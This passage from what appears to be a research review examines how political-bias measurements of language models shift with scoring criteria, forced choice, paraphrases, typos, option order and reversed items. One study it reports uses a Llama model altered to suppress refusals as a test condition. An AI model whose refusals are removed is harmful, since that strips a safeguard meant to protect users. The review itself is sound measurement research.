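Counting which sides appear in an answer is a crude measure of balance, because an answer can mention a right-leaning argument in half a sentence and give three paragraphs to the left-leaning reply. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again by stricter criteria, using only the mainstream questions and no system prompt.

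By one criterion, an answer leaned left if it preferred the left-leaning arguments or gave the right-leaning ones no substantial consideration. By this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, though only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments substantively. The share for Claude was 29.5%, and all of those answers gave right-leaning views real consideration. Another criterion was the answer's overall position, including its evidence, hedges and conclusion. On this criterion, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were firmly on the left. Claude's answers were 81.1% even-handed and 15.8% centre-left.

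The Post's prompt greatly increased the share of one-sided answers, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left without it. Someone looking only at the model's 15.8% share of left-only answers would have missed most of that lean.

These figures depend on what the scoring models count as a fair hearing. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but the two scoring models disagreed more often about answers written without the word limit. Most of those disagreements arose because Claude Fable 5 counted an answer as presenting both sides even if it gave right-leaning ideas little credence. An answer may also follow the evidence and still count as left-leaning. Economists have plenty of evidence that tariffs do harm, and many Republicans used to cite it, but an answer that opposes tariffs may be labeled left-leaning.

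### When forcing a choice is informative

The stricter scores give some support to researchers who force a choice. A model could always set out both sides but pick the left-wing policy whenever a user asks it to decide. It would pass a test that counts arguments, but few people would call it neutral. *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023), an essay in the conservative magazine The American Mind, described this pattern early on. ChatGPT hedged "almost to a fault" on open questions, but when users made it pick a side, it sometimes preferred Democratic positions on issues such as gun control.

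*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from research on social stereotypes. It added options such as "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. The models used these options, but when they chose an answer, their preferences closely resembled those under forced choice. How often a model abstained was also a poor guide to how biased it was. If political questions work the same way, a model that often gives neutral answers may still have a lean, and forcing a choice can reveal it.

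Forced judgments can also be quite reproducible. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot set-ups from Mistral, Google and Anthropic score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States, twice a day for 30 days. When a chatbot refused, he tried again in a new chat. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. Two different set-ups gave the same action opposite signs on the same day in only 4.3% of comparisons. This is much steadier than the 2024 compass results would suggest. But Vasilyev kept the wording of the request the same throughout, so he tested repetition, item order and the choice of chatbot, not paraphrase. The agreement also can't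 show whether the chatbots share a bias or are judging consequences soundly.

The main objection to forcing a model to choose is that it produces a preference even where the model has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced-choice test would have turned all of these answers into choices. The objection is strongest at temperature zero, because the answers then don't show how close each decision was. Researchers who force a choice can reduce this problem by reporting the probability of each option, or the split over many repeated answers, along with how often the model declines to choose when allowed to.

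*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) counts an answer such as "I think both sides have real merit" as taking a position, because the model presents it as its own view. It defines a refusal as an answer in which the model declines to give any view of its own. A political compass test without a neutral option has no place for either answer, although only the refusal leaves the model's position unknown.

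A model could mention the other side in every answer and still write better arguments for one party than for the other, so this habit does not measure fairness by itself. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a training method that raised a model's even-handedness score from 82% to 98%. When users asked for one side of an argument, the model volunteered opposing points about as often as before (43% of the time, compared with 39%). The researchers regard such caveats as mostly a matter of style.

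Whether a test should force a choice therefore depends on what the model will have to do. A model that ranks policy proposals or scores grant applications cannot just list both sides, so a test of that work should require a decision. But a model asked for voting advice can decline to choose. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. In 576 answers to requests for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a vote outright only twice. But when it could draw on its memory of the user, its answers to the election questions moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through what they emphasised. Forcing ChatGPT to pick a vote would tell us little about the answers these users read, and would miss the small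 slant in them.

Even when a model has to make a decision, its agreement with general statements may be a poor guide to what it will decide. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models on a Swiss voting advice questionnaire and on Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens on the questionnaire but moved to the centre on the referendums, where two models voted no whatever the political direction of the proposal. The possibility that a model will lean politically when it has to decide is therefore a good reason to test it on the decisions it will face, but a weaker reason to make it agree or disagree with the compass's 62 statements.

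## How far do political answers move when the wording changes but the meaning does not?

Röttger and colleagues reworded the question around each compass statement but not the statement itself. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) reworded the statements too. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and translated them into English. One statement is that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the entrance.

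Ceron and colleagues' dataset, ProbVAA, contains five further versions of each statement. Three are paraphrases, one is a negation ("should not be able to"), and one is an opposite that reverses the meaning without the word "not" ("should be unable to"). They gave all the versions to three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Google's Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5. They used six different instructions, swapped the order of the two answer labels, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. A model passed every test on a statement if its 30 answers clearly favoured one side, favoured the same side for the paraphrases and the swapped labels, and favoured the other side for the negation and the opposite.

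Llama 2 70B, the largest of the openly available models, gave a statistically clear answer to more than 80% of the statements. Mistral and Flan-T5 did so for about 40%. Some answers also changed with the instruction. GPT-3.5 took the same side under all six instructions on 82.8% of the statements, Llama 2 70B on 74.8%, and the smallest Llama 2 on 35.9%.

For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements in four versions each. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they tend to be opposed. A consistent respondent should therefore score close to 1 on paraphrases and well below 0 on the other two versions.

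| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students under paraphrase but reversed its answers much less reliably when the meaning reversed. Acquiescence would produce this pattern, because a model that agrees with every statement will also agree with both its paraphrase and its negation. The students may also look more consistent than they would in separate interviews, since they saw all the versions in one questionnaire and could remember their earlier answers.

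### Policy areas with and without a consistent position

Ceron and colleagues then looked at the stances each model took on the statements where it had passed every test. Annotators had linked 193 of the 239 statements to eight policy positions, such as a more restrictive migration policy or a larger welfare state. A model's score for each position could range from −1 (full opposition) to 1 (full support).

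The medium-sized and large models clearly supported a larger welfare state and a liberal society, and gave milder support to a liberal economy and restrictive public finances. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 clearly favoured environmental protection, and the two larger Llama models favoured it moderately. GPT-3.5 and the two larger Llama models also supported law-and-order policies, which are usually right-wing. The models generally took no clear side on migration, and only Flan-T5 favoured an open foreign policy. The two smallest models gave too few reliable answers in most areas to have a position.

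Overall the models agreed most with left-wing parties, and they were still closest to the left when Ceron and colleagues analysed agreement and disagreement separately. They separated the two because left-wing and centrist parties tend to agree with the statements in these questionnaires and right-wing parties tend to disagree, so a model that agreed with everything would look left-wing. They conclude that the models had political biases on particular policies but no consistent worldview across them.

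This filtering gives a more trustworthy picture of the positions that pass the tests, but it leaves out the model's other answers. Someone who asks about a statement that failed the tests still gets an answer, and its direction may depend on how they phrase the question.

### Why a few paraphrases are not enough

A test with three paraphrases can easily miss one that changes the answer. In *Yes, no, maybe?*, Haller, Vamvas and Jäger (2024) used 500 paraphrases of each compass statement and found that even models with high overall stability reversed their answers under certain paraphrases. If a model keeps to one side under 95% of possible paraphrases, it would change sides on about 25 out of 500, but a researcher who tried only five would see no change 77% of the time.

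Haller and colleagues also found that models tended to agree more with statements that had a positive tone. Two paraphrases can propose the same policy in more or less positive words, so tone could account for some of the reversals. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) uses 50 paraphrases for each question from a Swiss voting advice questionnaire. In one example, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" between two versions that mean roughly the same thing.

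A single model's answers were far more stable on some statements than on others. Röttger and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded only the question. The two models they tested kept to one side on most of the compass statements. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tried five prompting techniques with nine models on 24 political issues and also found that only some positions moved.

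The unstable statements may simply be those on which the model was nearly undecided. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of "agree" by half a unit on every statement. A probability of 55% then falls to about 43%, which reverses the most likely answer, but a probability of 95% falls only to about 92%. An average flip rate therefore doesn't describe either the nearly undecided statements or the firmly answered ones well. It makes more sense to report stability for each statement, because stable answers on some issues don't show that the model's answer on another is stable.

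### Paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as trust, democracy and what is morally justifiable. They altered each question or its options in ten ways and asked every version 25 times, which produced 167,400 responses. They counted a model as robust on a question only if its 25 answers to the altered version had exactly the same distribution as its 25 answers to the original.

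The table shows the share of questions that met this standard, for the changes that affected the question's text.

| Change | Average of nine models | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped within words | 50% | 76% | 73% | 11% |
| Five words replaced by synonyms | 50% | 58% | 60% | 13% |
| Random wrong letters | 41% | 52% | 68% | 5% |
| Letters from neighbouring keys | 40% | 58% | 66% | 0% |
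| Whole question paraphrased | 36% | 66% | 55% | 2% |
| Paraphrase with options in reverse order | 28% | 44% | 24% | 0% |

Combining a paraphrase with reversed options changed answers the most. Among single changes to the text, paraphrasing had the largest effect overall, but typing errors had nearly as large an effect, and a larger one on Llama 3.3 70B. Typing errors have no political content, so much of the apparent sensitivity to a question's phrasing may be sensitivity to any change in the text.

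The strict measure exaggerates the instability of models whose answers vary anyway. If a model chooses between two options with equal probability, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt will have identical counts only about 11% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B's answers varied a lot when a prompt was repeated, so its very low scores are partly due to chance. This explanation doesn't apply to Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. On the ten-point questions, both gave the same answer every time a prompt was repeated, yet across all the questions a paraphrase changed their answers 47% of the time.

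When a model changes its answer on a long scale, the change may be small. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions. But for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbours. Under Rupprecht and colleagues' test, a model fails whether it moves from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale or from 1 to 10.

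### Are larger and newer models steadier?

Larger models usually gave more consistent answers in these studies. In Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters kept the same answer after a paraphrase on 66% of questions, compared with 16% for the one with 8 billion, 10% for 3 billion and 2% for 1 billion. The trend is much weaker across models from different companies. Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, at 53% each, nearly matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's 55%, so training must matter as well as size.

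Some studies found that rewording had little effect. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* tested how models voted on Dutch and Norwegian motions when prompts had reordered clauses, synonymous verbs and different degrees of assertiveness. Smaller models occasionally changed their vote, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini remained highly stable. The models' overall ideological positions and their agreement with each party were stable across all versions of the prompt. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), an early study that used six extra prompts and six paraphrasing tools, also found the models' political leanings moderately stable. Both results are consistent with the evidence of individual reversals, because an average over many items can stay about the same when a few answers change.

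Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, tested five somewhat newer models, though all are well behind the leading models of late 2026. They had GPT-4o-mini generate 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, then checked the paraphrases by hand and corrected about 7% of them. The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". On average, about 91% of the answers from DeepSeek Reasoner, a model that reasons before answering, matched its majority answer to the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent but still scored high.

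The gap was much wider when Alhetelah and Ahmad corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three steadier models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. High raw consistency with a low kappa usually means that a model gives one answer most of the time. A model that says "yes" at random to 95% of questions would give matching answers to a question and its paraphrase about 90% of the time. Llama 3 70B's low kappa also shows that large models aren't always steady.

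Some of the changed answers in this study may have been reasonable. One question asked whether higher education should be free for students, and paraphrases of it asked whether that would be "fair" and whether students should have a "right" to it. A person could want free universities without thinking anyone has a right to them.

DeepSeek Reasoner's narrow lead also doesn't show that reasoning makes answers steadier, because two models that were not built specifically for reasoning did almost as well. Debevc and colleagues' comparison of Qwen with and without reasoning is better evidence that it does, because it used the same model both times, although the sampling settings differed.

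### Unrelated text before the question

Prompts often contain text unrelated to the political question at the end. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each compass statement. Six articles were about everyday objects such as a table or a sink, six about kinds of music, and six about American presidents. The models answered in free text, and another model classified the positions. Combining ten phrasings of the question with four instructions to take a clear stance gave 40 compass scores per article.

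The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to suppress refusals. It took no clear stance in about 5% of its texts, compared with about 35% for the original. Paragraphs about a table, a bottle, a cup and a plate each moved the altered model between 0.9 and 1.2 points to the right on the economic axis, about the distance between Trump and Biden on the compass's 2020 chart. A paragraph about gospel music moved it 1.5 points in the authoritarian direction on the social axis. The article on Trump, which is plainly relevant to politics, moved it much further, by 5.3 points to the right and 3.0 points towards authoritarianism.

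The objects had no statistically significant effect on Mistral 7B, in its original form or with its refusals suppressed. Reggae and hip-hop, which had hardly moved the altered Llama, moved both versions of Mistral about a point or more to the left. These models are small, and D'Avenia and Basile used only one paragraph for each subject, so the results are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would respond to an unrelated passage earlier in a conversation.

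In the altered Llama, all six objects pushed both scores in the same direction, though not all of the shifts were significant. A table, a bottle and a cup have no obvious political message in common, so the presence of extra text probably mattered more than its subject. Role-play explains some of the other shifts. After the article on Trump, the model sometimes imitated him, and after the article on sinks it once began an answer "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)". But D'Avenia and Basile found that "As a ..." phrases of this kind were about as common after the articles on objects as without any added text, so imitation probably does not explain most of the shift that the objects caused.

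### Changing only the grammar

Ordinary paraphrases change vocabulary, length, tone and grammar all at once, so they can't show which of these moved the answer. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, isolated the grammar. They started from the 239 English statements in ProbVAA, kept the negations and opposites, and added four rewrites that preserve the meaning:

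- a change between active and passive voice;
- an it-cleft, such as "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request";
- a wh-cleft, such as "What the organizers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate";
- a support verb construction, which replaces a verb with a verb and a noun, as in "make a request for" instead of "request".

Two sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen 3 rated each version 30 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Huang and colleagues counted a flip only when a model leaned clearly towards agreement or disagreement on each version and the two leanings were inconsistent. A model should stay on the same side when a statement is made passive and change sides when it is negated.

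Flip rates varied with the rewrite, from 3.5% to 27.0% for Gemma 3 4B, 0% to 19.0% for Gemma 3 12B, 0% to 23.0% for Qwen 3 4B, and 0% to 14.3% for Qwen 3 14B. Negations and opposites caused the most flips, and support verb constructions the fewest. Grammar alone almost never reversed a clear position in the two larger models, which flipped on at most 3.1% of the statements even when Huang and colleagues combined two meaning-preserving rewrites in one sentence.

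Larger models flip less often partly because they take fewer clear positions. Gemma 3 4B leaned clearly on nearly every statement, but Gemma 3 12B did so on only slightly more than half, and its answers to the rest could not count as flips. An it-cleft typically moved the 4B model's rating by 1.2 points and the 12B model's by 0.9, but the 12B model's ratings also differed less between policies. For both models, the variance caused by an it-cleft was about a third of the variance between policies. The 12B model was more stable on passives, where this ratio was 14%, compared with 28% for the 4B model.

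Clefts may also legitimately affect answers. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests a contrast with other things they might request, which the plain statement does not. Both versions describe the same policy, but a respondent might reasonably feel a little differently about the cleft.

### Tracing the shift inside the network

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network a changed answer can be undone. These models process a prompt through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, called activations, that represents what the model has computed for it so far. One component of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another, the MLP, transforms the information already at that token. Both add their results to the list, which then passes to the next layer.

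The method, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original statement and save its activations at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rating.
2. Run it on the rewritten statement and record the new probabilities of the seven ratings.
3. Run the rewritten statement again, but replace the activations of one component in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probabilities have moved back towards those for the original statement.

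For the last step, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If $d_0$ is the distance between the original and the rewritten statement, and $d_{\text{int}}$ is the distance that remains after the replacement, the restoration score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{int}}}{d_0}.$$

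A score of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the original probabilities, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Replacing the full output of a middle or later layer restored the original answer best. Replacing only the attention or MLP output worked much less well, and in the larger models it mostly moved the rating towards neutral. The pattern was similar for all the rewrites examined, whether they preserved or reversed the meaning. This suggests that a change in the model's judgment reaches the final rating by much the same route, whichever kind of rewrite caused it.

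Replacing the last layer's entire output at the final token must fully restore the original answer, because that output determines the probabilities of the next token. How early restoration begins to work is more informative. Every prompt ends with "Score:", so the activations there can reflect the statement only after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. Strong restoration from the middle layers onwards shows that by then the final token holds enough information about the model's judgment to determine the rating.

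The intervention by Huang and colleagues does not show where the model first treated the two wordings differently. That could have happened in earlier layers, at the tokens of the statement itself. They did not intervene on those tokens because the two versions often differ in length, so there is no obvious way to match their tokens.

Of the four models, only the two with 4 billion parameters provide patching evidence about unwanted shifts, in which the answer changed but the meaning did not. In the two larger models, meaning-preserving rewrites caused too few flips to analyse, so Huang and colleagues patched only negations and opposites, using pairs in which the model had correctly changed sides. The patching results for the larger models therefore concern correct responses to a change of meaning.

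## Do the order, labels and scale of the answer options decide the answer?

Rearranging the answer options can change a model's answer even when the wording of the question stays the same. The measured size of the change depends partly on how the researcher extracts the answer from the model.

Many studies use only the probabilities of the option letters. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher takes the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If the model would almost certainly begin with a word such as "Sure", "A" might have a probability of only 0.03 and "B" 0.01, but the researcher would still record the answer as 75% A.

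Researchers can instead let the model write its answer but restrict it to the listed options, by instruction or by blocking all other tokens. They can also let the model answer freely and then classify its response.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to answer letters with the answers they wrote to 414 opinion questions. The likeliest letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many, but not all, of the mismatches. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", "C" was the likeliest letter about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, although its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

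In five of the six models, the written answers also varied less when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, which stay the same whatever the order. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose letters and text already matched, where the two methods did about equally well.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of generating survey responses on ten open-weight models that played American and German respondents. It presented the options with and without letters, each in the original and reverse order. For some of the methods, the table shows Fleiss's kappa, which measures how well the answers agreed across these four layouts and has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

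| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Probability after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Written answer restricted to the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, much of the apparent sensitivity to layout therefore came from using token probabilities, and a user who reads the model's text would see far less of it. But the prompts in this study described each respondent's background, often including party and ideology, which probably helped keep the answers stable, and a model asked for its own view has no such description.

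### The preference for "A"

The best-known evidence of label effects comes from the probabilities that models assign to answer letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took their 25 census questions from a survey that asks for facts about the respondent, such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, and nearly all answer "no" to the one about giving birth. But each base model's answers were about as spread out on one question as on another, which suggested that something other than the questions was driving them. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seemed to represent a mostly male population when the options for sex were in the standard order and a mostly female one when the order was reversed.

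To measure this, the researchers presented the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and calculated

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter "A" and $k$ is the number of options. With two options, the A-bias is 0 if the letter makes no difference and 0.5 if the model always picks "A". All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was as strong after instruction tuning or RLHF as in base models. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It also persisted when the researchers moved the label "A" to random places in the list, so the letter had an effect of its own.

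Models differ in which answer letter they choose most often. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review this research and cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on a balanced set of 1,000 questions. One Llama model chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often, at 32.3%. Removing the letters cut one measure of GPT-3.5's imbalance from 5.5 to 1.0, but moving the letters to different positions made little difference. Rupprecht and colleagues, by contrast, found a preference for the last option. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to every model's scores.

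### What averaging over both orders does

The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in each order and average the results. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 regardless of the question. It appears to agree 90% of the time when "agree" is option A, and 10% of the time when "agree" is option B. The average is 50%, so the model no longer appears to favor either answer.

| Model | "Agree" is A | "Agree" is B | Average |
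|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers "A", ignores the question | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No preference at all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefers "A" strongly and "agree" mildly | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The average alone cannot distinguish the first two models, although the first reverses its answer whenever the order changes.

For the third model, averaging the probabilities from the two orders understates how much it favours "agree". Its preference for "agree" adds 0.5 to the log-odds of agreeing, and its preference for option A adds 2 when "agree" is A and subtracts 2 when "agree" is B. The log-odds are therefore 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other. The averaged probability is 55%, but without the letter preference the model would agree 62% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead gives $(2.5-1.5)/2 = 0.5$, which corresponds to 62%. This works only if the two preferences add together in the log-odds,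 as they do here.

This shrinkage could partly explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got almost uniform answers after averaging from small base models, which had the strongest A-bias. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the larger base models' answers became just as even. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. GPT-4's answers most resembled people's, but even they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

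An even split is not unreasonable when a chatbot has to state its sex, so these questions are a harsh test. But the researchers found that models also seemed closest to groups whose answers were evenly divided on opinion surveys.

### Do models share people's response biases?

People are also sensitive to the order and form of the options, so models might simply have learned human habits. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew surveys. They took 50 answers to each version from nine models, all variants of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. Five of the changes are known to affect people:

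- replacing a choice between alternatives with a leading question ("Wouldn't you agree that...");
- asking about forbidding instead of allowing;
- reversing the order of the options;
- adding "don't know" to a scale with a middle option, which draws some people away from the middle;
- removing the middle option, which moves people to the mild options on either side.

The other three were spelling changes that people read past without changing their answers, such as swapped letters within words.

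No model both shifted in the same direction as people after the first five changes and kept its answers the same after the spelling changes. All of the models reacted significantly to some of the spelling changes. The Llama 2 base model with 70 billion parameters came closest to the human pattern, but spelling changes still moved its answers on three of the five sets of questions. The chat versions, which had gone through RLHF, generally reacted less than base models to the changes that affect people. They reacted more strongly to the spelling changes in 23 of 29 comparisons. People are easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models did not show this pattern.

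Some pairs changed the meaning of the question as well as its form. In one pair, one version asked whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden "in any way". A respondent could consistently reject both. The spelling changes don't alter the meaning, so the models' reaction to them is stronger evidence that models do not respond to surveys as people do.

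### Can rankings survive when scores do not?

The layout of the answer options may change each model's score without changing how the models rank. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers with American public opinion, then repeated the comparison with the options shuffled. The similarity scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they most resembled stayed largely the same. For example, after shuffling, the similarity score of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 fell from 0.721 to 0.708 for liberals and from 0.661 to 0.639 for very conservative people.

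Santurkar and colleagues put each question's answer options in one random order and used that order for every model. This is a weaker check than averaging over every order, because a model that tends to pick "A" still picks it when "A" stands for a different answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all the orders, most of the differences between models disappeared.

The September 2026 benchmark GYROval also relies on rankings. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and measures how often a model picks the more secular or "emancipative" one, where "emancipative" means favouring personal autonomy and equality over obedience. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had them play four roles. Changing the role shifted the average score by 22% of the scale. The rankings in the four roles still agreed well above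 chance. Agreement was 0.74 on the emancipative scenarios and 0.51 on the secular ones, where chance would give about 0.25 and perfect agreement 1. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

Didenko and colleagues did not vary the order of the options in the main run. In the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second 129 times. The second option was also longer on average and more hedged. A model that prefers the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipative in every role, topic and language, and its rank could be stable for that reason. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its surviving records omit the number of scenarios, the models and the effect sizes. Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun part of the benchmark in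 both orders.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used both orders, suggests that order can have little effect on the results. In replications of political science studies, a model chose between pairs of statements. Reversing the pair changed 8.8% of its choices in one study and 8.5% in another, compared with 1.4% when it received the same request again. In the first study, the model leaned towards whichever statement came second, but it hardly leaned either way in the other. Even so, scores based on many such choices correlated at 0.982 between the two orders. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the response scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

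### Forced choices and Likert scales

Asking a model to choose between two concrete options, as GYROval does, avoids acquiescence because there is no statement to agree with, but it also removes any neutral answer. Didenko and colleagues modelled GYROval on an earlier benchmark, CDEval. Their review describes a CDEval spot check in which GPT-4 answered six scenarios in free text, and five of the six answers favoured neither option.

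The review finds no consensus about whether multiple-choice or open-ended questions are better. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment was stronger without a closed list of options, whereas Moore's group found models relatively consistent across the two formats. Shen and colleagues gave ten models the World Values Survey and found strong option preferences under every scoring method. Their most robust method scored the probability of each complete answer, which conflicts with the evidence in favour of written answers. Some of these results are compatible, because resembling a culture is different from answering consistently. Overall, the results give little support for treating either format as neutral.

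The number of points on a scale also matters. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), alignment scores were substantially worse on two-point scales, while results on scales with four or more points were comparatively stable. Whether the scale started at its positive or negative end usually made no significant difference.

### Reversed items and other corrections

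Averaging over orders can't remove a tendency to agree, but pairing each statement with its opposite can. Suppose a model rates a statement $f$ and its opposite $r$ on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Then

$$\text{position} = 3 + \frac{f-r}{2}, \qquad \text{response bias} = \frac{f+r}{2} - 3.$$

A model that gives both statements a 4 has a neutral position of 3 and a bias of +1. A model that gives the first a 5 and the second a 3 has the same bias but a position of 4.

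Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. On a 300-item personality questionnaire, people who scored high on the ordinary items tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that scored high on the ordinary items tended to score high on the reversed ones too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so acquiescence explains only part of the bias. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but most still differed from people.

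Meyer and colleagues also found that models look consistent when nearly all the items in a questionnaire run in the same direction. Across 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking, the average correlation between items was 0.61 in such questionnaires and near zero when half the items were reversed. Reversing the whole response scale did not solve the problem. The questions were not political, and some, such as whether the respondent likes parties, make little sense for a chatbot. But Ceron and colleagues found a similar weakness when they negated policy statements.

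When money is limited, testing both orders is usually better than repeating one order more times. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. Three repeats in each order gave 62.5% agreement, against 60.9% for six repeats in one order at the same cost. The gain is small, but repeating one order cannot show whether an option's position affects the answer. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove this effect.

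These corrections have limits. Reversed items still need to be true opposites, and a neutral score may not mean a moderate view. Trying several scales shows whether a result depends on the scale, but not which scale is right. If a model supports a tax on a two-point scale but chooses "neither agree nor disagree" on a five-point one, averaging the two answers would hide the fact that it supports the tax only when there is no middle option.

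## Do politically loaded words and assumptions pull the answer their way?

Unlike most of the rewordings in the previous sections, a politically loaded question contains one side's words or assumptions, so we would expect the answer to move towards that side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this movement ideological mimicry and built a dataset, POLI-SHIFT, to measure it. It covers ten topics, including abortion, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two of the countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country.

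The baseline questions come from national election surveys, which avoid partisan wording. Three treatments add a political signal. The first changes the contested terms in a question, the second builds a partisan premise into it, and the third puts a short biography of the user before the unchanged baseline question. Seven open-weight models and three closed ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) answered on a five-point scale. For the first two treatments, they also answered in free text of up to 50 words. Three of the open-weight models scored these texts on the same scale, without being told which model had written them. The median of the three scores was within one point of the human annotators' median for 95% of 200 sampled texts.

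### One question in two vocabularies

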